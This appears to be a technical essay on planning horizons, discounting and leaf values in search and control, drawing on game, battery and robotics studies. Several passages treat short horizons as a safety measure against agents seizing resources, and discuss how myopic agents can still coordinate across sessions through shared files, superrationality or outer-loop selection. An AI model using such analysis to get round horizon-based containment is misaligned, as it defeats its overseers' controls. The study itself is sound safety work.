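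It can happen because errors in the leaf scores don't always cancel out on the way up. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the program and has ten legal moves. The player to move in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. The program labels each leaf "won" or "lost", gets 10% of the labels wrong at random, and picks at random between moves that look equally good. Its chance of choosing the winning move is then:

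| Search depth | Chance of finding the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 15% |
| Random guess | 10% |

At depth 2, the opponent has ten replies to the winning move, all of which lose. Minimax scores a move by the opponent's best reply, so if the program mislabels even one of the ten, the winning move looks like a losing one. The chance that all ten labels are right is 35%. With two moves per position, the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 is much smaller, from 90% to 86%.

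In the example, each position has many moves, neighbouring positions often have different true values, and the leaf score can take only a few values. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Dana Nau and colleagues linked these three features to the problem in a 2010 analysis. Nau and colleagues also found that the problem isn't widespread in real games, though it occurs in certain parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah.

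Real games also tend to contain wins at many depths, and a program can recognise a checkmate with certainty wherever it finds one. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested whether this matters by running the same program with two scoring functions. Deeper search made the program play worse when the scoring function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

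Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They generated artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*. In a won position, one move is guaranteed to preserve the win, and the critical rate is the probability that any other move gives it up. For each setting they created 500 games and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At 0.9 this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and when the search explored widely. At 0.5 it almost never happened. Minimax was also vulnerable, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

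UCT can fail in this way even if every score is correct, because it averages those scores. In the ten-move game, 100% of positions one step below the winning move are won, compared with 90% below a losing move. The figures are 10% and 9% two steps down, and 91% and 90.9% three steps down. If a search spreads its simulations evenly, most of the positions it reaches are these deeper ones, and the averages for good and bad moves become almost the same.

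It is unclear how far this carries over to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled. But the rate varies between positions in chess, whereas it is constant in their games. They leave open whether the problem occurs in practice, and advise users to plot performance against the search budget before relying on a larger budget.

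### Leaf scores when players hide information

Unlike the states discussed so far, states in poker and other games with hidden information don't all have a true value that a leaf score could approximate. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 point from the loser, or 2 points if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%.

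Suppose the first player searches one step ahead, to the point where they have chosen but the opponent hasn't. Rock, paper and scissors are each worth exactly 0 on average against an opponent who plays the best strategy, so all three leaves score 0 and the search gives no reason to prefer one mixture over another. The first player might then always play rock, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper and win every time. The leaf scores are correct for an opponent who never changes strategy, but a real opponent's best reply depends on how often the first player picks each option.

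Brown and colleagues solve this by giving each leaf several scores, one for each strategy the opponent might follow from there on:

| First player's choice | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

At the depth limit, the opponent must pick the same column for all three rows, because they can't see which row they are in. The only mixture that doesn't lose on average against any column is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, so the search now finds the right answer. Brown and colleagues prove that, with enough opponent strategies at the limit, this method works for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

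In practice a few strategies were enough. The poker program Modicum used ten strategies at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. It beat two earlier champion programs, Baby Tartanian8 by 6 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand and Slumbot by 11. With a single score per leaf, the same program lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 and roughly drew with Slumbot. Preparing Modicum took 700 core hours, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8.

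The scores at the limit come from a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game that Brown and colleagues compute in advance. Modicum stops its early searches at the end of a betting round, but the scores there include estimates of how the rest of the hand will go.

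## How a cutoff and a discount factor treat the same future

An agent that simulates five steps chooses Work over Build, because Build yields no reward until the tenth step. An agent with a discount factor counts Build's later rewards at a reduced weight. To compare the two rules purely as weights on time, suppose every leaf value is zero, so nothing after the first H steps adds to the score of a planner with a cutoff.

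Work gives a reward of 1 every step, so its discounted value is 1/(1−γ). Build gives a reward of 5 every step after a nine-step delay, so its discounted value is 5γ^9/(1−γ). Under a cutoff of H steps, Work is worth H, and Build is worth 5(H − 9) if H is above 9.

| Rule | Work | Build | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 19.4 | Build |
| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | 5 | 3.4 | Work |
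| Cutoff, H = 5 | 5 | 0 | Work |
| Cutoff, H = 10 | 10 | 5 | Work |
| Cutoff, H = 11 | 11 | 10 | Work |
| Cutoff, H = 12 | 12 | 15 | Build |

The discounting agent builds whenever 5γ^9 is more than 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.836. At that threshold its effective horizon is only about 6 steps, so rewards that start well beyond it can still determine the choice, whereas rewards beyond a cutoff have no effect. Even with a cutoff of 10 steps, the same length as the effective horizon for γ = 0.9, the planner chooses Work, because it compares one reward of 5 with ten rewards of 1.

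### The discounted tail

How much does a planner miss if it discounts rewards and also stops after H steps? Suppose every reward lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. The discounted rewards it leaves out then add up to at most

γ^H·Rmax + γ^(H+1)·Rmax + γ^(H+2)·Rmax + … = γ^H·Rmax/(1−γ).

(If the planner uses a leaf value, the error in that value, multiplied by γ^H, takes the place of this tail.) An endless stream of maximum rewards is worth Rmax/(1−γ), so the tail is at most a fraction γ^H of the largest possible total. To keep it below a fraction p, the planner needs

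H ≥ ln(1/p) / ln(1/γ).

When γ is close to 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so the required depth is roughly ln(1/p) times the effective horizon. For p = 1%, that is about 4.6 effective horizons.

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest share beyond the effective horizon | Depth that leaves out at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 |

A planner that chooses again at every step needs somewhat more depth, because it can make a small mistake each time. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), a paper on planning by random sampling, gives an upper bound of 2γ^H·Rmax/(1−γ)² on the reward the agent can lose to the cutoff over its whole run. With γ = 0.9, keeping that loss below 1% of the largest possible total takes 73 steps instead of 44. Beyond that depth, the cutoff makes the agent hardly more short-sighted than its discount factor already does.

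### A constant chance of stopping

γ can stand for an agent's chance of surviving each step, as with the robot that might break after any step. The agent then has a γ^t chance of still running t steps from now, so its expected undiscounted reward equals the discounted sum of rewards.

With γ = 0.9, the agent has a 38.7% chance of lasting through the nine steps of building. If it does, it can expect ten more steps with a reward of 5 each, or 50 in total, so its expected reward from the start is 38.7% of 50, or 19.4. With γ = 0.8, the chance of finishing falls to 13.4% and the expected reward after building falls to 25, so the expected reward from the start is 3.4.

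A planner with H = 5 chooses as if the agent were certain to stop after exactly five steps. The average lifespan for γ = 0.8 is also five steps, but some lifespans are much longer, and those are the ones in which Build is worthwhile. A discounted sum is a weighted average of the cutoff sums for every possible H, where each weight is the chance of stopping after exactly H steps.

A moving horizon also keeps pushing the assumed stop back, which is why it can lead an agent to revise its plans.

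### Raising the stakes

If Build's payoff rises from 5 to 500 per step, the agent with γ = 0.8 values Build at about 335 and Work still at 5, so it now chooses Build instead of Work. The planner with H = 5 still values Build at 0 and Work at 5, so it chooses Work no matter how large Build's payoff is.

In general, the discounting agent builds if the payoff per step is more than 1/γ^9:

| Rule | Payoff per step above which the agent builds |
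|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 2.6 |
| γ = 0.8 | 7.5 |
| γ = 0.5 | 512 |
| γ = 0.1 | 1 billion |
| Cutoff of 9 steps or fewer | No payoff is enough |

A large enough reward can outweigh any discount factor above zero, but not a cutoff. This matters for safety because an agent might gain far more from taking over resources than from ordinary work. A designer can still choose a discount factor that rules Build out, but only by knowing both the largest possible reward and the delay. If no step's reward can exceed 5, for instance, any γ below 0.836 works. Choosing a cutoff requires knowing only the delay.

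The cutoff ignores large losses in the same way. Suppose an action earns 1 extra now and causes a loss of 1,000 ten steps later. With γ = 0.8, that loss counts for about 107, so a discounting agent avoids the action. A planner with H = 5 takes the action because the loss falls beyond its horizon.

### When a longer horizon changes nothing

A cutoff restricts an agent only if it is short enough to change what the agent does. With γ = 0.9 and no cutoff, Build is the better choice. If the planner also stops after H steps, it chooses Work up to H = 13 and Build from H = 14 onwards. The tail bound gives a slightly higher threshold of H = 16, because from that depth onwards the rewards past the cutoff can't add up to 9.4, which is Build's lead without a cutoff.

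This is an example of a *turnpike theorem*, or planning-horizon theorem. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions:

1. For each state, compare the value of every action when the future is unlimited. Let Δ be the smallest gap between a best action and one that isn't best.
2. As the planning horizon grows, the values the planner computes get closer to the unlimited-future values.
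3. At some depth, every computed value is off by less than Δ/2. An inferior action can then gain less than Δ/2 from the error and the best action can lose less than Δ/2, so the inferior action can't overtake it.

From that depth on, the first action of the finite plan is also a best action for the unlimited future. The proof works for any fixed leaf values, although they affect what that depth is.

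The name "turnpike" comes from long road trips, where the fastest route usually joins a motorway early and leaves it near the destination. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes the classical result for long finite plans: the best path approaches the best steady state, stays close to it for most of the plan, and moves away only in the final periods. A receding-horizon planner carries out only the first action of each plan, so it never reaches the periods in which the plan moves away from the steady state.

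The theorem has exceptions. Piunovskiy notes that if two actions are equally good for the unlimited future, a finite plan may reject one of them at every depth. Without discounting, the computed values can grow without limit, so step 2 fails. Piunovskiy proves a version for this case, with average reward per step as the long-run objective. The proof requires that, as the horizon grows, the value of one extra step becomes the same from every state, and the result may not hold otherwise.

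The critical depth depends on the task, which makes it hard for a designer who wants a short-sighted agent to choose a cutoff. Without discounting, a cutoff of H = 11 or less blocks Build. If building took ninety steps instead of nine, any cutoff up to H = 112 would block it. A limit of 50 steps would therefore rule out the ninety-step project but have no effect on the nine-step one.

### How far ahead a battery has to plan

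Some battery operators buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The batteries run for years, but the operators often plan only a day or two ahead. In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) look for the shortest planning horizon that is certain to give the right decisions for the coming day, whatever happens to prices after the horizon ends. Operations researchers call such a horizon a *forecast horizon*.

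Their test requires solving the planning problem twice, once with the battery ending the window as empty as possible and once with it as full as possible. The horizon is long enough if and only if both plans can leave the same amount of energy in the battery at the end of the first day.

Sometimes no horizon is long enough to keep the required final state from affecting today's decision. Suppose a half-full battery loses 20% of its energy in each cycle of charging and discharging, today's price is 100, and every later price is 90. If the battery must end empty, the best plan is to sell today, when the price is highest. If it must end full, the best plan is to keep the energy, because replacing each unit sold at 100 would cost 90/0.8 = 112.5. As long as prices stay at 90, the best action today depends on the required final charge, however long the horizon.

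Prat and colleagues applied the test to Danish electricity prices from late 2024. For a store that takes 9 to 12 hours to fill or empty, the shortest sufficient horizon was often longer than the 48 hours commonly used in practice. For stores about five times slower, it was always well above 48 hours. The longest was 410 hours. A slow store that leaked 1% of its energy per hour needed a shorter horizon than one that didn't leak. The leak works much like a discount factor, since energy bought now for use in the distant future will mostly have leaked away by then.

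A planner with a much shorter horizon can still earn nearly as much money. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) simulated batteries using a planner with a plain cutoff, which puts no value on energy left at the end of its window. As they lengthened the window, revenue typically stopped rising at 5 to 8 hours for batteries that take one hour to fill or empty, and at 20 to 36 hours or more for six-hour batteries.

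These figures are lower than those of Prat and colleagues partly because Prat and colleagues require the first day's decisions to be right for every possible later price, while the simulations measure revenue on particular two-week price series. The simulations also tested no window longer than 36 hours, so they could have missed small gains from longer ones.

### Shorter horizons for poor models

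In these comparisons the planner knows the prices within its window. If its predictions contain errors, looking further ahead can make its decisions worse. *HaM-World* found this for simulated robots. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) had earlier explained why it happens when an agent estimates its world model from limited data.

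They separate the discount factor used to judge the agent, γ_eval, from a lower one, γ, that the planner uses. The loss is the reward the agent gives up compared with the best possible policy, judged with γ_eval in the real world. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(γ_eval − γ)·Rmax / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + 2·Rmax/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / (2n) ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times each action was observed in each state, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal under the planner's γ, given the known rewards.

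The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. It grows with γ partly because a longer horizon increases P. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies. Only one can be optimal if γ = 0 and each state has a single most rewarding action, but at least 256 can be if γ is close enough to 1. The planner then has more chances to overfit by picking a policy that looks good only because of errors in its model.

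Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with γ_eval = 0.99. The best γ for planning averaged well below 0.99, and it rose as the agent got more data. They found the same pattern for search depth in UCT, the Monte Carlo tree search method, on a task in which a robot collects rock samples. The simulator was accurate, but a limited number of simulations gave only a rough estimate of each action's value. The robot always earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

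Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, regard this bound as loose because it doesn't depend on the problem's structure. For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the first part of the bound 90·Rmax, when the largest possible discounted total reward is 100·Rmax. Their own bound includes how much an agent's actions affect later states. If the actions have no such effect, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing.

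Lefebvre and Durand also study agents that can't observe the full state. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. For each version they calculated the *Blackwell discount factor*, the point above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. (For Work and Build it is about 0.836.) This threshold tended to fall as the agent could observe less, and it was 0 when all ten states looked the same.

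They then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart with five different discount factors. With accurate sensors, the highest value, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower value could do better, and with heavy noise none of the agents learned the task. The experiment covered one simple task and the agents had no planner, so it is more direct evidence for lowering the discount factor than for making a search shallower.

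The battery simulations of de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues show the same effect with a true cutoff. They added errors to the price forecasts, with larger errors further ahead, and looked for the horizon that earned the most. These are the results for prices modelled on Estonia's day-ahead market:

| Time to fill or empty | Nearly perfect forecasts | Typical day-ahead errors | Errors ten times larger |
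|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 hours | 26 hours | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 hours | 29 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |

The exact figures matter less than the trend, because revenue often barely changes when the horizon is a few hours longer or shorter than the best one. When forecast errors were of the typical day-ahead size, looking too far ahead usually reduced revenue only slightly. There were exceptions, such as a four-hour battery that lost 30% of its revenue in one series with smaller price swings.

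This gives engineers a reason unrelated to safety to choose short horizons, but the reason gets weaker as models improve. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) builds on the result of Jiang and colleagues for an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent's model improves as it collects data across tasks, so the paper proposes gradually raising its discount factor. A developer who shortens a planner's horizon only for better performance would therefore have reason to lengthen it again later.

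### How much lookahead common tasks need

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures how much lookahead 155 standard test tasks require. The tasks were shortened Atari games, levels of other video games and small grid worlds, all deterministic and 10 to 200 steps long.

For every sequence of k actions, their method plays randomly to the end of the task m times and averages the results. They combine k and m into one measure, k + log_A(m), where A is the number of actions. They call this the effective horizon, though it differs from 1/(1−γ). In 104 of the 155 tasks, k = 1 was enough, so an agent could play perfectly by choosing the action with the best average result under random play.

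For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, the measure is at most 10.2. Freeway is one of the tasks with k = 1, so the search is only one step deep, and the rest of the 10.2 comes from the number of random playouts, up to about 25,000 per action. Each playout runs to the end of the 50 steps, so the search's scores include rewards from the whole task. The 10.2 therefore doesn't mean that a ten-step cutoff would be enough.

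The relevant quantity for a strict cutoff is the *effective planning window*, Laidlaw and colleagues' term for the number of steps within which rewards alone are enough to identify the best action. This window can differ greatly from the playout measure. Suppose every correct action earns 1 point immediately. A window of one step is enough, and the playout measure is also small. Now suppose the agent receives all its points at the end of the task. The playout measure stays the same, because random play still reaches the end and collects the points. But the window has to cover the entire task, because a planner with a shorter cutoff would score every action as zero.

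## What repeated replanning does to a fixed horizon

A receding-horizon planner with H = 5 compares Work and Build again at every step. It gets the same answer each time, so it keeps choosing Work and never gets closer to the payoff. If someone else had already completed six of the nine building steps, the planner would choose Build, because it would predict rewards of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 for finishing the job, a total of 10, compared with 5 from Work.

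Replanning moves the planning window without lengthening it, so the agent counts different rewards from one step to the next.

### Plans that change without new information

An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it abandons its own plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather take $100 immediately than wait a day for $110.

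Each time a fixed-length horizon moves forward a step, one more reward enters the window. The agent's objective tomorrow therefore differs from its objective today, and the best plan for one may not be the best for the other.

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which weighting schemes avoid the problem. Write w(k, t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number c_k such that

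w(k, t) = c_k · w(1, t) for every t ≥ k.

The weights on the remaining rewards can all grow or shrink together, but their ratios have to stay the same.

- **A constant discount factor** passes. Here w(k, t) = γ^(t−k), so moving forward one step divides every remaining weight by γ.
- **A fixed lifetime** passes, because each reward has a weight of 1 or 0 and keeps it throughout.
- **A moving horizon** fails. With H = 20, the reward at step 21 has a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1.

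If the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, a constant discount factor is the only consistent choice. The economist Robert Strotz reached this conclusion in 1955.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, using a simulated agent that plans by Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step route with a reward of 1,000 at the end. With a constant discount factor, it always followed the plan it had made one step earlier. They also tried hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights on future rewards fall quickly at first and then more slowly. In one of eleven hyperbolic settings, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start the long route. It did this 200 times and earned 792, while agents that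 took the long route earned 33,000.

### Postponing a reward for ever

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly a moving horizon can do. In their example, an agent can collect only one reward, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, always rising but never reaching 1.

With H = 2, the agent at step 1 compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects and earns nothing.

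A longer window doesn't help. With H = 100, the best plan is to collect at the last step of the window, so the first action is still to wait.

| Agent | Collects at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon, H = 1 | Step 1 | 1/2 |
| Moving horizon, any H from 2 up | Never | 0 |
| Fixed lifetime of 10 steps | Step 10 | 10/11 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Step 3 | 3/4 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9, with a moving cutoff at H = 2 | Step 3 | 3/4 |

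The discounting agent stops at step 3 because waiting for 4/5 would be worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It makes the same choice if its planner looks just two steps ahead. More generally, Lattimore and Hutter show that cutting off a consistent scheme does little harm if the cutoff is far enough away.

They note that people use agents with moving horizons for all kinds of problems, especially games, and that serious trouble of this kind seems rare there. They guess that few games reward waiting in this way.

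### Procrastination in working controllers

The problem does occur outside games. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found it in a neural network that plans movements for simulated robots. In one task, the network has to push a T-shaped block to a target position. It plans five short bursts of action at a time, and during training it was rewarded for being close to the goal at the end of the fifth.

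The controller succeeded in 88% of 50 trials when it carried out all five bursts before replanning, but in only 52% when it replanned after every burst. More frequent replanning should normally help, so Bansal and colleagues suspected a bug and first ruled out six other explanations.

The cause was that the deadline moved back every time the controller replanned. If the goal was one burst away, a plan that reached it in the first burst scored the same as one that took all five. The controller tended to choose the slower plan, carry out its first burst, and then replan. Bansal and colleagues call this "horizon-reset procrastination". Allowing the controller up to four times as many actions made no difference, because it had settled at a distance from the goal where new plans no longer brought it closer.

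The fix was to train the controller to reach each goal as quickly as the recorded example did. Success then rose to 94% with replanning after every burst and stayed at 88% with full plans, though with only 50 trials that difference could be due to chance.

Control engineers know a similar failure. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example that could describe a machine. Idling costs 1 per step. Starting the machine also takes one step and costs 1, but after that it alternates between steps that cost 0 and 1.5, an average of 0.75, so it should start at once.

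With H = 3, however, starting now costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, while idling for one step first costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The delayed plan has the lower total because the window ends just before the step that costs 1.5. The controller therefore idles, replans, and idles again. The same happens for every odd H from 3 up, while for even H the machine starts immediately.

Their remedy is to make the weights fall in a straight line across the window. For H = 3, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so starting now costs 1.5 and idling first costs 1.67. Schwenkel and colleagues still aim for the best long-run average cost, and they use the falling weights to keep the end of the window from dominating the first action. These weights fail Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the controller can still change its plans, but under suitable conditions its average cost approaches the best possible as the window grows.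 Some problems need a very long window. Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues (2024), in *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions*, found that other ways of reducing the weights can do much better with short ones.

### Planners that predict their own later choices

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes time inconsistency as a planning error in which an agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. The H = 2 agent waits at every step because it wrongly expects to collect at the next one. A natural remedy is to have it predict its later choices correctly.

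According to Cohen and Elliott (c. 2010), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, this would make the limited horizon pointless. They study investors who assess risk over a moving period, such as the next year. Their argument is recursive:

1. To choose well today, the agent has to predict what it will do tomorrow.
2. Tomorrow's choice will depend on tomorrow's window, which ends one day later than today's. The agent therefore has to consider that extra day now.
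3. Tomorrow's choice will also depend on what the agent expects to do the day after, which brings in another day, and so on without end.

Cohen and Elliott conclude that the agent might as well consider the more distant horizon directly.

The argument assumes that the agent expects to keep running, knows that it will replan with a moving window, and can predict what it will then choose. An ordinary receding-horizon planner does none of this. It fills in the rest of its plan with the actions that look best from the current window, as if it were going to carry them out.

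Even if the assumptions hold, an agent can predict what will happen on a distant day without counting that day's rewards. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player who knows how the later players will choose. In the waiting example with H = 2, a player who expects the next one to collect will wait, because the larger reward is still inside its window. A player who expects the next one to wait will collect now, because otherwise no reward would fall inside its window. The players therefore alternate between waiting and collecting.

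Which players collect can depend on when the last chance to collect comes, even if that is far in the future. If it comes at step 100, the player at that step collects, so the player at step 99 waits, the player at step 98 collects, and so on back to step 1, where the player waits. If it comes at step 101, the pattern shifts by one step and the player at step 1 collects.

| Agent with H = 2 | Last chance at step 100 | Last chance at step 101 | No last chance |
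|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't predict its later choices | 100/101 | 101/102 | 0 |
| Predicts its later choices | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 or 2/3 |

A fact about step 100 can therefore change what the agent does at step 1, even though the agent still counts only two rewards. In the Build example with H = 5, starting to build gives up a reward now and can't bring any reward within the window, whatever the agent does later, so an agent that predicts itself perfectly still chooses Work. Distant rewards count only if the designer also extends the objective, as Cohen and Elliott suggest.

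Self-prediction is also difficult in practice without a final date, because the "sophisticated" agent described in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) works out its choices backwards from that date. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a consistent set of choices still exists under mild conditions, but there may be more than one, as the last column of the table shows.

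An agent that doesn't predict its own later choices can do better, as it does in the first two columns. Cohen and Elliott prove a general result like this for investors who can always sell everything at the end of the window. In their example, an investor looks two periods ahead. The first period is mildly favourable, the second is bad and the third is very good. The investor initially plans to sell after the first period, but by then they can see the third, so they hold on. After allowing for risk, the original plan was worth 0.19 and holding through all three periods is worth 0.47. The value of the original plan was a lower bound on what the investor would achieve. But the proof assumes a final date, and without one the waiting agent gets nothing.

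### A trader that lasts one day

A fixed lifetime avoids these problems within a single run. But suppose a company uses a trading agent that counts only the money in its account at the end of the day, and starts a new copy every morning. The copies share an account, so one day's trader can affect the next day's profits. (Language-model agents can affect later sessions through the notes and files they leave behind.)

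For illustration, say a trader normally earns 10 a day, and can spend 1 on setting up a trade that brings its successor 3.

| | Prepares for its successor | Doesn't prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor prepared | 12 | 13 |
| Predecessor didn't prepare | 9 | 10 |

Today's trader earns more by not preparing, whatever its predecessor did. Tomorrow's trader can't reward it for preparing, and can take the benefit without preparing anything itself. In an online debate about such an agent, one side therefore argued that the traders would never cooperate.

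The other side considered how developers would choose the trader. If they run each candidate for 100 days and compare average daily profits, a trader that always prepares earns almost 12 a day and one that never prepares earns 10. Choosing for one-day returns would favour the trader that prepares, even though no trader gains from its own preparations.

Both arguments are right, but they apply to different comparisons. Preparing wins if each candidate starts from the account its own earlier copies left, while not preparing wins if both candidates start from the same account each morning. One participant pointed out that a strategy might be an exception if it leaves positions that lose money for any successor who doesn't continue it, though this would be difficult with ordinary share trading.

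A trader might also decide to prepare without any such selection. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers agents that can press a button to benefit themselves at their successor's expense. Each agent reasons much like its predecessor, so it can treat its own choice not to press as evidence that its predecessor didn't press either, which makes not pressing look better by 9 points. The paper calls this reasoning "superrationality" and treats it as a problem for short-sighted agents. It works only for an agent that uses its own actions as evidence about things they can't affect, which evidential decision theory recommends but causal decision theory rejects. It also fails if the agent can check what its predecessor did, as a trader could by looking at the account.

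### Selection by an outer training loop

Developers can create the first kind of comparison by accident. Many training methods have an inner loop, which adjusts each model, and an outer loop, which compares models and keeps the best. Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the developers keep the one that does best in the final game. An agent is then more likely to be kept if anything in the first 99 games helps it in the last.

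Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their own future selves. Cooperating reduced the current reward by half a point and increased the next reward by one point. The inner loop used γ = 0, so a successful short-sighted learner should never cooperate, and without an outer loop the agents almost never did.

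The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the inner loop still had γ = 0, many agents now cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared rewards from only a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit when rewards are compared. They found the same effect without an outer loop in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With γ = 0 and a particular starting set-up, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The rewards they recorded for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation,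 so cooperating looked as good as defecting.

Each policy in the main experiment was a single number, the probability of defecting. Such a policy can't contain a forecast or a long-term goal, yet selection made the policies act as if the future mattered. The result bears on a dispute in the comments on *non myopia stories*, which imagines an outer loop that selects stamp-collecting agents every 50 days. One commenter objects that this would produce agents that repeat whatever earned stamps in the past, not agents that calculate how to get the most. Another replies that selection would eliminate purely backward-looking agents because others would outperform them. The experiment supports the first commenter's point that preparing for the future doesn't require planning, but its policies were too simple to show what selection would do to more capable agents.

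Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner receives the benefit of each investment. In most settings, it reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no run of the Q-learning test had agents cooperating most of the time.

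In a simulated news service, the learner predicted which articles users would click on, and its recommendations gradually changed their interests. Population-based training improved the predictions but also made users' interests change faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this effect. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best behaviour in one may no longer be the best in another.

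## How leaf values bring back the distant future

A five-step planner that ignores rewards after step five keeps choosing Work, however often it replans. Many modern planners estimate the reward that would come after each simulated plan ends and add it to the plan's score. With a good estimate, the same five-step planner chooses Build.

### The objective with a leaf value

A planner of this kind scores each plan as

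r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

where s_H is the state in which the plan ends and V(s_H) is its leaf value. The rewards that V stands for start H steps from now, so the planner multiplies them by γ^H.

Suppose V is exact, meaning V(s) is the largest discounted total reward an agent can get from state s onwards. Any endless stream of rewards splits into the first H rewards and the rest, so a plan's score is the largest discounted total the agent can get if it starts with that plan's H actions. An unlimited planner would rank the plans by the same number, so it would make the same choice as the depth-H planner for any H.

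With γ = 0.9, Build is worth 19.4 to an unlimited planner. A planner with exact leaf values gets the same figure at every horizon:

| H | Discounted rewards inside the window | Discounted leaf value | Score for Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 6.1 | 19.4 |

At H = 5, a plan that builds at every step ends with four steps of building left, so its leaf value is 0.9⁴ × 50 = 32.8 and its score is 0.9⁵ × 32.8 = 19.4. Working for five steps and then building scores 15.5, and working forever scores 10, so the planner builds.

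*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) points out that this works only if the rewards in the window, the multiplier on the leaf and the leaf value all use the same discount factor. For example, if a designer puts leaf values computed with γ = 0.8 into a five-step planner with γ = 0.9, Build scores 6.0 and Work scores 7.0, so the planner chooses Work.

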